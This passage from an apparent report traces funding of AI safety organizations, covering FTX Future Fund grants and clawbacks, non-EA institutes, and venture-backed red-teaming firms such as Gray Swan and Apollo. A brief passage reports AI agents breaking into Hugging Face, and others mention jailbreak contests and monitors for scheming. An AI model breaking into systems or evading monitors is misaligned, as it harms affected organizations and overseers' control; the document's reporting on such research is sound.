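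Most of the money went to large awards. Of the 262 awards, the 41 of at least $500,000 accounted for $109 million, while the 119 below $50,000 came to only $2 million. Fortune (2022) pointed out that some of the largest went to organizations close to the fund's team. They included $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which listed both Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers.

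### The awards to safety organizations

The table includes Effective Ventures because it was the legal host of several EA organizations.

| Recipient | Promised | Paid | Returned or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | At least $26.8 million | $26.8 million in 2022 | Paid back an equal amount |
| Redwood Research | $6.6 million | Nothing | Nothing to return |
| CAIS | At least $6.5 million | At least $6.5 million | Bankruptcy estate sought a subpoena in October 2023 |
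| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million | About $4 million | Estate rejected a partial settlement and went to court |
| ARC | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | Returned by 2024, less costs |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | At least $255,000 | Amount not documented | Returned all it had received |

An archived copy of the fund's grant list from July 2022 names many other recipients but does not show which of them had been paid. The largest AI safety award on it was $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant. AI Safety Camp was due $290,000, and the forecasting group AI Impacts $250,000. Rethink Priorities, the legal host of Epoch and later Apollo, was due $700,000. Another $250,000 was for prizes in a contest, one of FAR AI's early projects, to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The list also included $95,000 to create Apart Research.

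The list also includes large grants for academic research. Alignment theory at Cornell's mathematics department is listed at $1.5 million. Two projects led by Berkeley professors are listed at $800,000 for Anca Dragan's and $600,000 for Sergey Levine's.

The live list on the fund's website was incomplete. A reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, visible on August 31, had later disappeared.

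FTX supplied about 98% of CAIS's total revenue for 2022, which Cause IQ, a compiler of charities' tax returns, puts at $6,660,060. Open Philanthropy awarded its first grant to CAIS in November 2022, but the money seems to have arrived later. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists two payments from Good Ventures in 2023 that add up to $9,185,729, exactly the sum of Open Philanthropy's two general support grants. FTX was therefore almost certainly CAIS's first large funder. This does not change CAIS's classification, since both funders belong to the EA network.

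FTX's investment in Anthropic was far larger than any of the grants. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022) cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. Anthropic received $500 million of that in exchange for shares.

### November 2022

The crisis began when CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported on FTX's financial ties to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away.

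On November 10 the Future Fund's team resigned. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. They also questioned whether the businesses behind it had been legitimate. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

When FTX collapsed, Redwood and others had made plans around money that would never come, and recipients who had already been paid did not know whether they could keep the money. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarizing a Reuters report, some researchers at leading universities had lost promised funds, while others were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

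The Alignment Research Center (ARC) quickly decided to return its FTX grant. It wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. ARC considered the decision unusually easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were willing to make up the difference. It thought the question was harder for organizations that had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

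### How a bankruptcy estate can reclaim a gift

A bankruptcy estate is a failed company's remaining assets, which a manager gathers for the people the company owes. John J. Ray III, who became FTX's chief executive when it failed, led that work. American law lets the manager ask a court to reverse some transfers from the two years before the bankruptcy, a process often called a clawback.

The estate can seek to recover a grant on two main grounds. It can try to prove that the company moved the money to cheat its creditors, or it can show that the company was insolvent and received nothing of reasonably equivalent value in return. The second ground doesn't require bad intent, and it fits gifts very well. A supplier who sold FTX computers in good faith can answer that FTX got the computers, but a charity can't point to anything it gave in exchange. The Future Fund was less than nine months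 old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, so every grant it had paid fell within the two-year lookback period.

If a charity had passed the money on, its grantees were also at some risk. They had additional defences because FTX had not paid them directly, but they would have needed lawyers to use them. GiveWell, which recommends global health and poverty charities, had this problem with a $1.5 million grant it had handled with another organization. The estate proposed that each of the two organizations repay half, minus legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds in May 2024, and the settlement protected the charities that had received the grant.

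### Recoveries and settlements

Stanford University agreed in September 2023 to return its gifts from FTX (Pollard and Randles, 2023). Lawyers for Bankman-Fried's parents, who had taught law there, called FTX's allegations of fraudulent transfers "completely false".

The estate also sought information from CAIS about payments FTX had made to it between May and September 2022. According to the court filing quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), CAIS refused to account for the payments voluntarily, and a phone call in August 2023 and emails in early October failed to settle the matter. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that the estate asked the court on October 25 for a subpoena covering the payments and any contracts.

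In the motion, the estate asked for documents rather than repayment. This shows that it was considering a claim, not that CAIS had done anything wrong. A successful claim could still have been very damaging, since $6.5 million was more than half of everything Open Philanthropy ever gave CAIS. Open Philanthropy made its exit grant in the same month as the motion, though nothing on record connects the two.

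In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced the largest settlement by an EA charity. Its British and American entities paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The money came either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to that use. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that any of the charity's staff, project leaders or trustees had known about the fraud.

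Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had spent nearly all of its FTX grants on the purposes FTX had chosen, including its shared offices. Lightcone said it offered the FTX estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash, and that the estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) settled and returned all its FTX money.

By early 2024, FTX customers seemed likely to get their money back without much help from the charities, according to a New York Times report that Samin (2024) passed on in *FTX expects to return all customer money; clawbacks may go away*. GiveWell settled three months later, so the improved outlook did not immediately end the recoveries. ARC had said it might reconsider returning its grant if customers were unexpectedly repaid in full, but it returned the money that year anyway, less legal and administrative expenses.

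By the time a court-appointed examiner reported in 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. Its lawyers had concluded that the smallest gifts were not worth pursuing, although some people with grants below $50,000 had received demand letters.

Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024) quotes a New York Times report that the estate had sold about two thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, more than 12 times what it had collected from the nonprofits. Customers were repaid in full only in the sense that they recovered what their accounts had been worth when FTX failed, and they did not get the full benefit of the later rise in bitcoin's price.

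The deadline for filing new clawback suits in the US passed in November 2024, and the estate does not appear to have asked for more time. Recipients who had signed agreements to extend the deadline, or who lived in countries with longer limits, could still face a claim. One former grantee whose award was too small to be worth reclaiming waited until the deadline passed, then gave the whole sum to charity. In February 2025 the estate began repaying customers, starting with $1.2 billion for people with smaller claims, according to Fortune (2025). It expected to distribute a total of up to $16.5 billion.

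### Who filled the gap

Open Philanthropy replaced much of the lost money for the best-known organizations. In November 2022 it awarded ARC $1.25 million, the same amount ARC was setting aside for FTX's creditors. The grant's description calls it a follow-up to earlier support and does not mention FTX, but the month and amount make it very likely that it replaced the FTX money. CAIS received its first Open Philanthropy award that same month.

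Redwood was in less danger because Open Philanthropy had already renewed its support that August, and Jaan Tallinn gave more through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2023. Smaller grantees had to compete for attention. Nonlinear, a small charity also on the Future Fund's list, offered bridge grants. The rush of applicants left without FTX money also delayed funding for the academics on Jacob Steinhardt's list, so the collapse could affect even people who had never applied to FTX.

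The figures for the three main recipients suggest that the field's money became more concentrated:

- Before November 2022, ARC had received almost five times as much from FTX as from Open Philanthropy. Afterwards it had $1,515,000 from Open Philanthropy and was preparing to return the FTX grant.
- CAIS went from depending on FTX for nearly all its revenue in 2022 to receiving about 71% of its recorded grants for 2023 and 2024 from Good Ventures. The rest included $2.5 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distributes money for many donors, and $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit.
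- Open Philanthropy provided 89% of Redwood's contributions in 2022. If FTX had paid its $6.6 million that year, the share would have been 58%.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) remained an alternative, but it has become less independent of Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). SFF lists both Tallinn and Moskovitz as sources for some of its 2026 grants, so an organization funded by SFF and Coefficient Giving could be receiving some of Moskovitz's money through both.

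### The name and the money

Some founders distanced themselves from effective altruism after the collapse, as Dan Hendrycks did in 2024. Such statements are poor evidence for the common argument that the collapse drove organizations away from the movement, because founders had an obvious reason to avoid a name that newspapers now associated with fraud, whether or not they had really broken with it.

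Legal structures changed more substantially. When Effective Ventures announced its settlement, it said it would turn all its projects into independent organizations within one to two years, because FTX's failure had made the disadvantages of centralization clearer. A claim against the host could threaten every project that shared its legal entity. GovAI had intended its sponsorship to be temporary, but it formed its British company in August 2024, eight months after this announcement, so the collapse probably influenced when it left.

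A project that left Effective Ventures with its own board could still apply to the same funder for its next grant. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* quotes accounts that name individual donors and Open Philanthropy as Effective Ventures' main sources of income.

The evidence for closer dependence on Open Philanthropy is stronger, at least for 2022 and 2023, because it comes from grants and tax returns rather than from what people called themselves. This dependence also explains how an organization could avoid the EA name while receiving most of its money from the EA network. CAIS depended on Open Philanthropy only briefly, since Open Philanthropy chose to end its support in October 2023.

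Losing the Future Fund probably narrowed the range of opinion among large funders less than the size of its grants would suggest. Beckstead's team had much the same outlook as Open Philanthropy and thought that others would have funded its staff's best grants anyway. Losing the regrantors mattered more. More than 100 people could propose a first grant and get an answer within days, and they funded many projects that the staff would not have found. Redwood could manage without FTX, but someone with an unusual idea and one well-placed friend probably lost their best chance of starting quickly.

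## Nonprofits founded outside effective altruist and rationalist networks

The FTX Future Fund's staff hoped to find founders outside their own circle but found few. Such founders existed, but many already had other funders. From 2017 onwards, people who were worried about biased algorithms and the power of technology companies started institutes with money from the Ford Foundation, the Nuffield Foundation and other large donors that had no part in effective altruism (EA). Some of these institutes want outsiders to check AI companies, as METR and Apollo do, but dismiss talk of human extinction.

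### AI Now and DAIR

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017 to study the social effects of AI, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. NYU Tandon's *The AI World Will Listen to These Women in 2018* describes Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft Research and Whittaker as a founder of Google Open Research.

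The AI Now Institute dates its independence to mid-2022, but it was still not legally independent in late 2025, when the technology nonprofit Aspiration was its fiscal sponsor. AI Now has since become a charity in its own right. GovAI also spent time under a sponsor after leaving Oxford, so the legal steps were much the same in both networks.

AI Now takes no money from companies. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks political funding, lists the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation among AI Now's donors. The list has no dates, so it does not show who donated first.

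Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, on the first anniversary of her public break with Google. She had studied algorithmic bias at Microsoft Research, then co-led Google's Ethical AI team until, by DAIR's account, Google fired her for raising issues of discrimination at work. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that DAIR had $3.7 million in funding, more than twice the start-up grant Apollo later received from Open Philanthropy.

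DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and Open Society as the first funders, and says they had long supported people in the field, including Gebru. Hendrycks and Gleave had the same advantage with Open Philanthropy. DAIR also began under a fiscal sponsor, according to Code for Science and Society's *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*. The foundations that fund "public interest technology" are also a network, and a newcomer they had never met would probably have found it as hard to enter as the effective altruist one.

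Classifying organizations by their founders' last employer would make AI Now and DAIR industry organizations, like ARC and METR. But the founders used their experience very differently. Unlike Barnes, Gebru did not need AI companies' cooperation. No AI company could have blocked one of DAIR's first projects, which used satellite images to trace the racial segregation of South African neighbourhoods over time.

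### An institute without a founder

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in early 2018 to gather evidence on how data and AI affect different groups of people, according to the institute's *Our funders*. The foundation had first spent six months bringing together bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and the Wellcome Trust to discuss the ethics of data and AI.

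The Nuffield Foundation promised the Ada Lovelace Institute £5 million over five years (Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute*). FHI had started with far less. An institute founded this way doesn't have to persuade a grantmaker to support an unknown founder, but at first it depends on one donor. Nuffield asked the new board to help find longer-term funding.

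Computer Weekly's list of the first board includes one person from the existential-risk field, Huw Price, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Price was also academic director of a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, which is a more obvious reason to have picked him. His seat would meet the broad threshold for an EA link only if the existential risk centre counts as an EA organization, which is doubtful because two of its three founders were Cambridge academics with careers in other subjects.

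### Consortia and public tests

Large technology companies started the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a place to agree on good practice. Its board includes people from Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as well as academics and a representative of the Ford Foundation. A body like this can bring companies together more easily than a critic can, but it would be a poor judge of whether their models are safe, because the companies help govern it.

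Partnership on AI once had members on both sides of the debate about extinction risk from AI. Its partner profiles include *AI Now Institute*, on a group concerned with rights, labour and bias, and *Future of Life Institute*, on a group concerned with threats to life as a whole.

MLCommons, another industry consortium, was known for measuring the speed of AI hardware before it released a safety benchmark, AILuminate, in 2024. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories, from hate speech to weapons that kill indiscriminately.

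The nonprofit Humane Intelligence involves members of the public in testing AI models. Its co-founder, Rumman Chowdhury, previously led Twitter's machine learning ethics team. In August 2023, the nonprofit helped run a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in which more than 2,000 people tried to make leading companies' chatbots misbehave. A crowd can find insults and stereotypes that a small team of specialists would miss. Crowd testing is much less suited to the questions METR studies, which require long tasks, close study of each run and considerable secrecy.

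### Encode

Sneha Revanur was 15 when she founded Encode Justice, now Encode, in 2020. She had joined a successful campaign against a state plan to let an algorithm help set prisoners' bail terms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*. Critics thought the system was racially biased. Her group of student volunteers first worked on bias, privacy and surveillance (The Williams Record). An InfluenceWatch profile from her student years lists as funders the Omidyar Network, two youth charities and a prize for work on race relations, none of which belongs to the EA network.

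In a 2026 interview with the EA charity 80,000 Hours about loss of control over AI, Revanur called her story "a bit of an outlier" in AI safety. In 2020 she had feared that officials would hand decisions to systems not good enough to make them, but by the time of the interview she feared that society was underestimating what AI can do. Friends had tried and failed to persuade her, but using ChatGPT in her first year at college changed her mind.

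ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The earliest grant to Encode that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists is $50,000 from Tallinn in 2024, followed by $516,000 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records another $250,000. If Revanur remembers correctly, she changed her views at least a year before this money arrived, so the grants did not cause the change, though the donors may well have chosen her because of it.

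The money came while Encode was changing from a youth movement into a professional lobbying group. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it had been hard to get political results with unpaid students. Staff ties to the AI safety field followed. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and Nathan Calvin, who had been senior policy counsel there, later became Encode's general counsel.

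Encode still has a mix of donors. Its *Donate* page lists the Heising-Simons and Archewell foundations alongside Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives of frontier AI companies but, unlike METR, accepts it from those AI companies' ordinary employees.

In 2025, suspicions about who was behind Encode led to a subpoena from OpenAI. By then, Encode had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring and was promoting SB 53, the successor to the vetoed bill. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin with the subpoena during dinner at his home. OpenAI called it routine litigation. Revanur regarded it as possible intimidation, though she acknowledged in a public statement that OpenAI could reasonably worry about collusion.

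Encode did not meet even the broad threshold when it was founded. Someone who looked only at its grants and staff since 2024 would probably conclude, wrongly, that it began in the EA network.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal had no trouble being taken seriously, because he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies modern AI. Like Revanur, he began to worry about catastrophe after ChatGPT appeared. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, he told Goldman (2026) that he had felt "desperate" because he did not know how anyone could solve the problem.

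In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit with just over 15 researchers, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Companies mostly train models to complete tasks or satisfy users, and Bengio thinks this can lead a model to hide its aims. A Scientist AI would have no aims to hide. It would learn to explain and predict the world, and answer questions with probabilities and reasoning that people could inspect. Developers might then use it to check the actions of a more capable AI agent. Bengio is very confident that this is possible, but accepts that few people who work on catastrophic risk are as hopeful.

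Yoshua Bengio started LawZero (2025) inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded, whereas Dafoe started his project at Oxford. Mila was LawZero's legal host and still runs its operations.

LawZero's funding came largely from donors who also fund the organizations in earlier sections. Its first supporters were Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Decoder put the total at nearly $30 million and wrote that many of these donors belong to the EA movement. That description fits Open Philanthropy. Tallinn, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is at least as close to the rationalists as to EA. Schmidt Sciences is outside both networks, and the community foundation's name gives little indication of who its donors are.

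Only part of LawZero's launch money has a public breakdown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $4 million from Tallinn to Mila in 2024 for the project "Safe AI for Humanity". That project was very likely LawZero under an earlier name, and if so, Tallinn supplied at least 13% of the launch money.

LawZero therefore meets the broad threshold from its first day. Evidence of personal ties to effective altruism (EA) is harder to find. Its board, announced in January 2026, consists of Bengio, the Nike Foundation's founder Maria Eitel, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, none of whom is known as an effective altruist. LawZero's website has a biography of Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, but does not explain her role at LawZero. Even a formal advisory role would be a weak tie to EA, since Barnes's own best-documented EA connection is a three-week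 bootcamp.

Bengio also had funding options that Hobbhahn lacked in 2023. The Gates Foundation was backing LawZero by January 2026, and a scientist of his standing could surely have raised much of the first $30 million elsewhere. That he took money from people who already shared his worry is better evidence of who was paying for this kind of research in 2025 than of his own background.

### China and Singapore

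Brian Tse founded Concordia AI in Beijing in 2020 to work on AI safety and governance in China. He had been one of GovAI's many policy affiliates, a loose connection to that organization. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in 2024. Neither organization appears among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for 2024 to 2026.

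The Singapore AI Safety Hub is thousands of miles from Berkeley but depends on a donor who also funds groups there, Jaan Tallinn. He gave it at least $300,000 in 2025 through another organization, Impact Academy, and at least $474,000 in 2026, by which time the hub had its own legal entity. Apollo and Epoch also started under host organizations before becoming independent.

### Which of them belong to the field?

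The organizations' subjects line up closely with their donors.

| Organization | Work on catastrophic risk | Documented EA-linked money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now | Rejects talk of extinction | None |
| DAIR | Rejects the EA version of "AI safety" | None |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Not its main subject | None |
| Encode | Since ChatGPT | Since 2024 |
| LawZero | Since its founding | Since its founding |

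Defining AI safety as work on catastrophic risk excludes the first three rows and keeps the two with EA-linked funding, which makes the field look more like a product of EA.

There are still good reasons to limit the category to work on catastrophic risk. People who do this work read each other's papers, compete for the same staff and study related questions. A bail algorithm can ruin lives without being highly capable or hard to switch off, and the remedy may be a discrimination lawsuit, which doesn't help determine whether a model deceives its developers.

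The narrow definition also fits how people describe themselves. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, Gebru (2022) argued that EA was driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Her claim has some support, because Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and FTX had invested in Anthropic. It would be odd to count her institute as part of a field she considers dangerous.

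In September 2026, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called extinction threats "fear-mongering" and said she worried far more about unreliable AI in life-or-death settings. Her colleague Boyan Milanov argued that "doomerism" has no scientific basis and helps companies write their own rules.

The narrow definition is partly circular. EA and rationalist writers did much to make catastrophe the central subject of AI safety, and funders from those networks then paid people to study it. If only organizations that study catastrophe count, a large share of them will have ties to those funders almost by definition. That share is not proof that only effective altruists and rationalists cared about the dangers of AI.

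A broader definition of the field would include anyone who tries to hold AI companies accountable for harm. Their practical demands overlap a great deal. Khlaaf wants AI companies to face independent oversight and real penalties, as airlines and banks do. Brundage's AVERI develops standards for outside audits, and Encode wanted SB 53 to require such audits, but negotiators removed the clause. A legislator drafting an audit rule can draw on the work of all three, even if their main concerns differ.

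The groups' subjects also overlap. AI Now once listed "safety and critical infrastructure" as one of its four research areas, and LawZero mentioned algorithmic bias alongside loss of human control in its launch statement. Encode and the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter rejecting what Encode calls a "false choice" in the debate over AI's risks. Tallinn's grants to the other side of the divide include $75,000 for the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing and $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell.

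The disagreement can also affect what an organization investigates. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Khlaaf said that ordinary security engineering would have stopped them well before they reached any data, while Apollo concluded that evaluators should start work earlier. Both may be right about what would have helped. But better security does not explain why the agents attempted the break-in, and an organization that regards that question as hype is unlikely to investigate it.

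A broad definition of the field also has no clear limit. If it includes a campaign against a bail algorithm, it might also include the technology programme of every civil liberties group, and a writer could make the EA share as small as they liked by adding more of these programmes. The narrow definition can inflate that share by leaving such work out, so any figure depends on how the field is defined.

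It seems better to select organizations by what they do than by which risks they fear. One workable rule would include any group that tests general-purpose AI models, tries to make them safer, or tries to change how their developers behave. Humane Intelligence and LawZero would qualify, and so would AI Now today, despite its contempt for talk of extinction. DAIR would not qualify on the basis of its satellite study, although its other work might be enough. Encode would qualify only from when it turned to the companies that build such models, and its entry would still have to record that it began with a campaign over bail.

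## Venture-backed evaluation and red-teaming firms

A founder who wants to test AI models can avoid grantmakers by starting a company and selling shares in it. Venture capital funds buy part of a young company, first in a seed round and then in larger rounds called Series A, Series B and so on. They expect many of the companies to fail and hope that a few will become valuable enough to sell or to list on a stock exchange. A grantmaker gets no money back, so it mainly asks whether the work would reduce a risk, while an investor also has to ask how many customers would pay for it.

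Much of what these firms sell is red-teaming, or attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. AI companies buy this before they release a model. Many more businesses use models that someone else built, and some will pay for software that monitors those models.

Eric Ho, who later co-founded Goodfire, made an early case for such companies on LessWrong in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023). Ho had already co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that had raised about $80 million. He argued that a company's growth would not depend on donors. He guessed, based on finance and cybersecurity, that a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of AI spending would go to risk and compliance. He accepted that any venture-backed company will probably fail, and that many of these companies would have to start with short-term safety problems.

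### Gray Swan

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter spent more than a decade at Carnegie Mellon University studying how AI systems fail under attack. Their company, Gray Swan, launched publicly on July 16, 2024. In its announcement, Gray Swan (2024) described its leaders as two Carnegie Mellon faculty members and two founders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). One of the CAIS founders was Dan Hendrycks, whom the company's website called "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

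The launch prompted the complaint that Hendrycks could profit from SB 1047, the California safety bill, because it would have required outside audits of large models. According to Pirate Wires, he replied that the audits would mostly check whether companies had kept their promises, as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that such an auditor would still need test results, which Gray Swan's tools could supply. That was a fair point, although other testing firms could have supplied the results too.

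Nine days after the launch, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company also said that it took no position on the bill and would never become a compliance auditor. If Hendrycks sold his shares as promised, he held none when the governor vetoed the bill.

When Gray Swan launched, it already had a British government contract worth about £129,000. It raised $40 million in May 2026, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). That is more than three times what Open Philanthropy gave CAIS in total. Wing Venture Capital and Madrona led the round, which also included the venture arms of Snowflake and Samsung. By then the company had more than 20 customers. Eleven system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks, cited its work.

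The investor Madrona wrote in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in two quarters. Madrona did not give the starting figure, and a young company's revenue can multiply quickly when it starts small.

Gray Swan also runs the Arena, a public contest in which people win money by getting AI models to break their rules. The company's funding announcement describes the contestants as more than 15,000 researchers and security professionals. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) gives a similar number for the contest's Discord channel, and reports that the best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to do this work now that models are harder to fool. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training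 certificates, and invites the best contestants to work on paid tests.

### Haize Labs, Irregular and Lakera

Three Harvard graduates, Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li, launched Haize Labs in June 2024, according to Best of AI's *Haize Labs is using algorithms to jailbreak leading AI models* (2024). Anthropic was already a client. In later recruiting text reproduced by Jobs Radar, the company also listed OpenAI as a client and said that its team had turned down doctoral places at Stanford and an offer from the start-up programme Y Combinator. Hendrycks and Gleave finished their doctorates before founding organizations, but Haize's founders had less need of academic credentials because they could show a customer that their software worked.

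Haize Labs raised a $12.5 million seed round led by the venture firm General Catalyst, according to company recruiting materials cited in Simplify's *Haize Labs*. The founders of Hugging Face, Okta, Replit and other technology companies also backed Haize.

Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, to test how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, became obsessed in grade school with Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that trick people into giving up control, so his concern about AI apparently didn't start with LessWrong.

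Lakera, based in Zurich, targeted businesses that feared their chatbots might reveal confidential data. According to Fortune (2024), it raised $20 million in July 2024, when David Haber was chief executive, Matthias Kraft chief technology officer and Mateo Rojas-Carulla chief product officer. The round brought its total funding to $30 million. A company with Lakera's customers doesn't need early access to unreleased models, so it has less need of friends at OpenAI or Anthropic.

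### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo Research turned to venture funding only after two and a half years as a sponsored nonprofit. It had grown tired of fundraising. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) wrote that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time and that it still wanted recurring seven-figure donations. When it became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in January 2026, it gave a more positive reason, saying that demand for its tests and research was growing quickly and that it thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up.

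Donors had paid for the research that the new company wanted to use. The company bought it from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside valuation, but Apollo did not publish the figure. Grants had also helped build the team, its reputation and its contacts at AI companies, which are much harder to value than software or research. Apollo pointed out that it had publicly discussed a possible conversion since 2023 and had told its donors about it. The donors could therefore have refused to give or asked for conditions.

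The nonprofit's future was still undecided in January. Apollo suggested that the nonprofit's remaining money might support the wider evaluation field or research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Besides 50Y, the investors in Apollo's seed round were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, and the individuals Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur. Apollo did not disclose how much it raised but said investors had offered more than it accepted.

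Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for independent "mission directors", who may put the mission ahead of profit. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first mission director, has one of the board's three current votes, and mission directors will have two of six if the board grows to that size. The other directors could outvote them in either case, and Apollo's announcement does not mention a veto. Kokotajlo's strongest power may be to resign and explain why, a threat that would be credible given what he was ready to lose when he left OpenAI.

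Luthien, the small nonprofit that also decided to become a PBC, studied Apollo's arrangement but relied more on its founders, giving their shares seven times the normal voting rights. Its charter also allows for a director who would guard the mission, but the company has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. The founders' extra votes protect Luthien from its investors as long as the founders stay committed to the mission.

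Apollo still expects philanthropy to pay for some of its governance work and research. Investors' money goes mainly into products. The first is Watcher, which lets a company's security staff monitor and control AI coding agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a single monitoring team with research and product halves. The researchers develop monitors, and the product staff make them usable for customers and report the results back. The researchers then publish what could help AI companies improve their own monitoring.

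AI companies had helped to finance related research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million. Apollo's grant was for work on monitors that detect scheming without looking inside the model. The forum did not publish individual sums. It is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which paid into the fund, as did Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations.

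This grant comes close to breaking Apollo's rule against taking grants from organizations it evaluates. No single donor can easily use a shared fund to reward or punish a tester, as OpenAI could with a direct payment. But the independent institute that first managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own forum then took over.

### Where the money and founders came from

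| Company | Round | Amount | Lead investors | Some other backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera | July 2024 | $20 million | Atomico | Citi Ventures, Dropbox Ventures, Redalpine |
| Haize Labs | Seed | $12.5 million | General Catalyst | Founders of Hugging Face, Okta and Replit |
| Apollo | January 2026 | Not disclosed | 50Y | Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF |
| Gray Swan | May 2026 | $40 million | Wing, Madrona | Snowflake Ventures, Samsung Next, Hudson River Trading |

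Lakera, Haize and Gray Swan raised venture capital, whereas most of the nonprofits relied on Open Philanthropy or Tallinn. The three companies' investors are ordinary technology funds, large companies and successful founders. Philanthropic funders can still match these sums for a few favourites, as Open Philanthropy's successor did with its $36 million grant to Redwood, but a new company no longer has to persuade one of two or three donors.

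Apollo's investors are much closer to its old donors. Juniper and Macroscopic are both known for backing AI safety, and SAIF is the Safe AI Fund. Apollo said it was working with investors who understood and supported its mission. This shows that Apollo could raise venture money without going beyond people who already shared its concerns. But an investor can care about AI safety without being an effective altruist, so these investments are not evidence of a tie to EA.

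Staff at AI companies could already help evaluators get access to models, and some have begun to invest in evaluation firms as well. Fortune (2026) reported in May that White Circle, a Paris company that checks the inputs and outputs of businesses' AI models, had raised $11 million. Its backers included Romain Huet of OpenAI and Durk Kingma, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Anthropic.

Fredrikson and Kolter were professors, Haize's founders came more or less straight from university, and Ho came from recruiting software. Hobbhahn is the only founder in this group whose earlier work on AI safety depended mostly on EA money and hosts. Gray Swan has a link under the broad threshold because Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy fellowship as a student.

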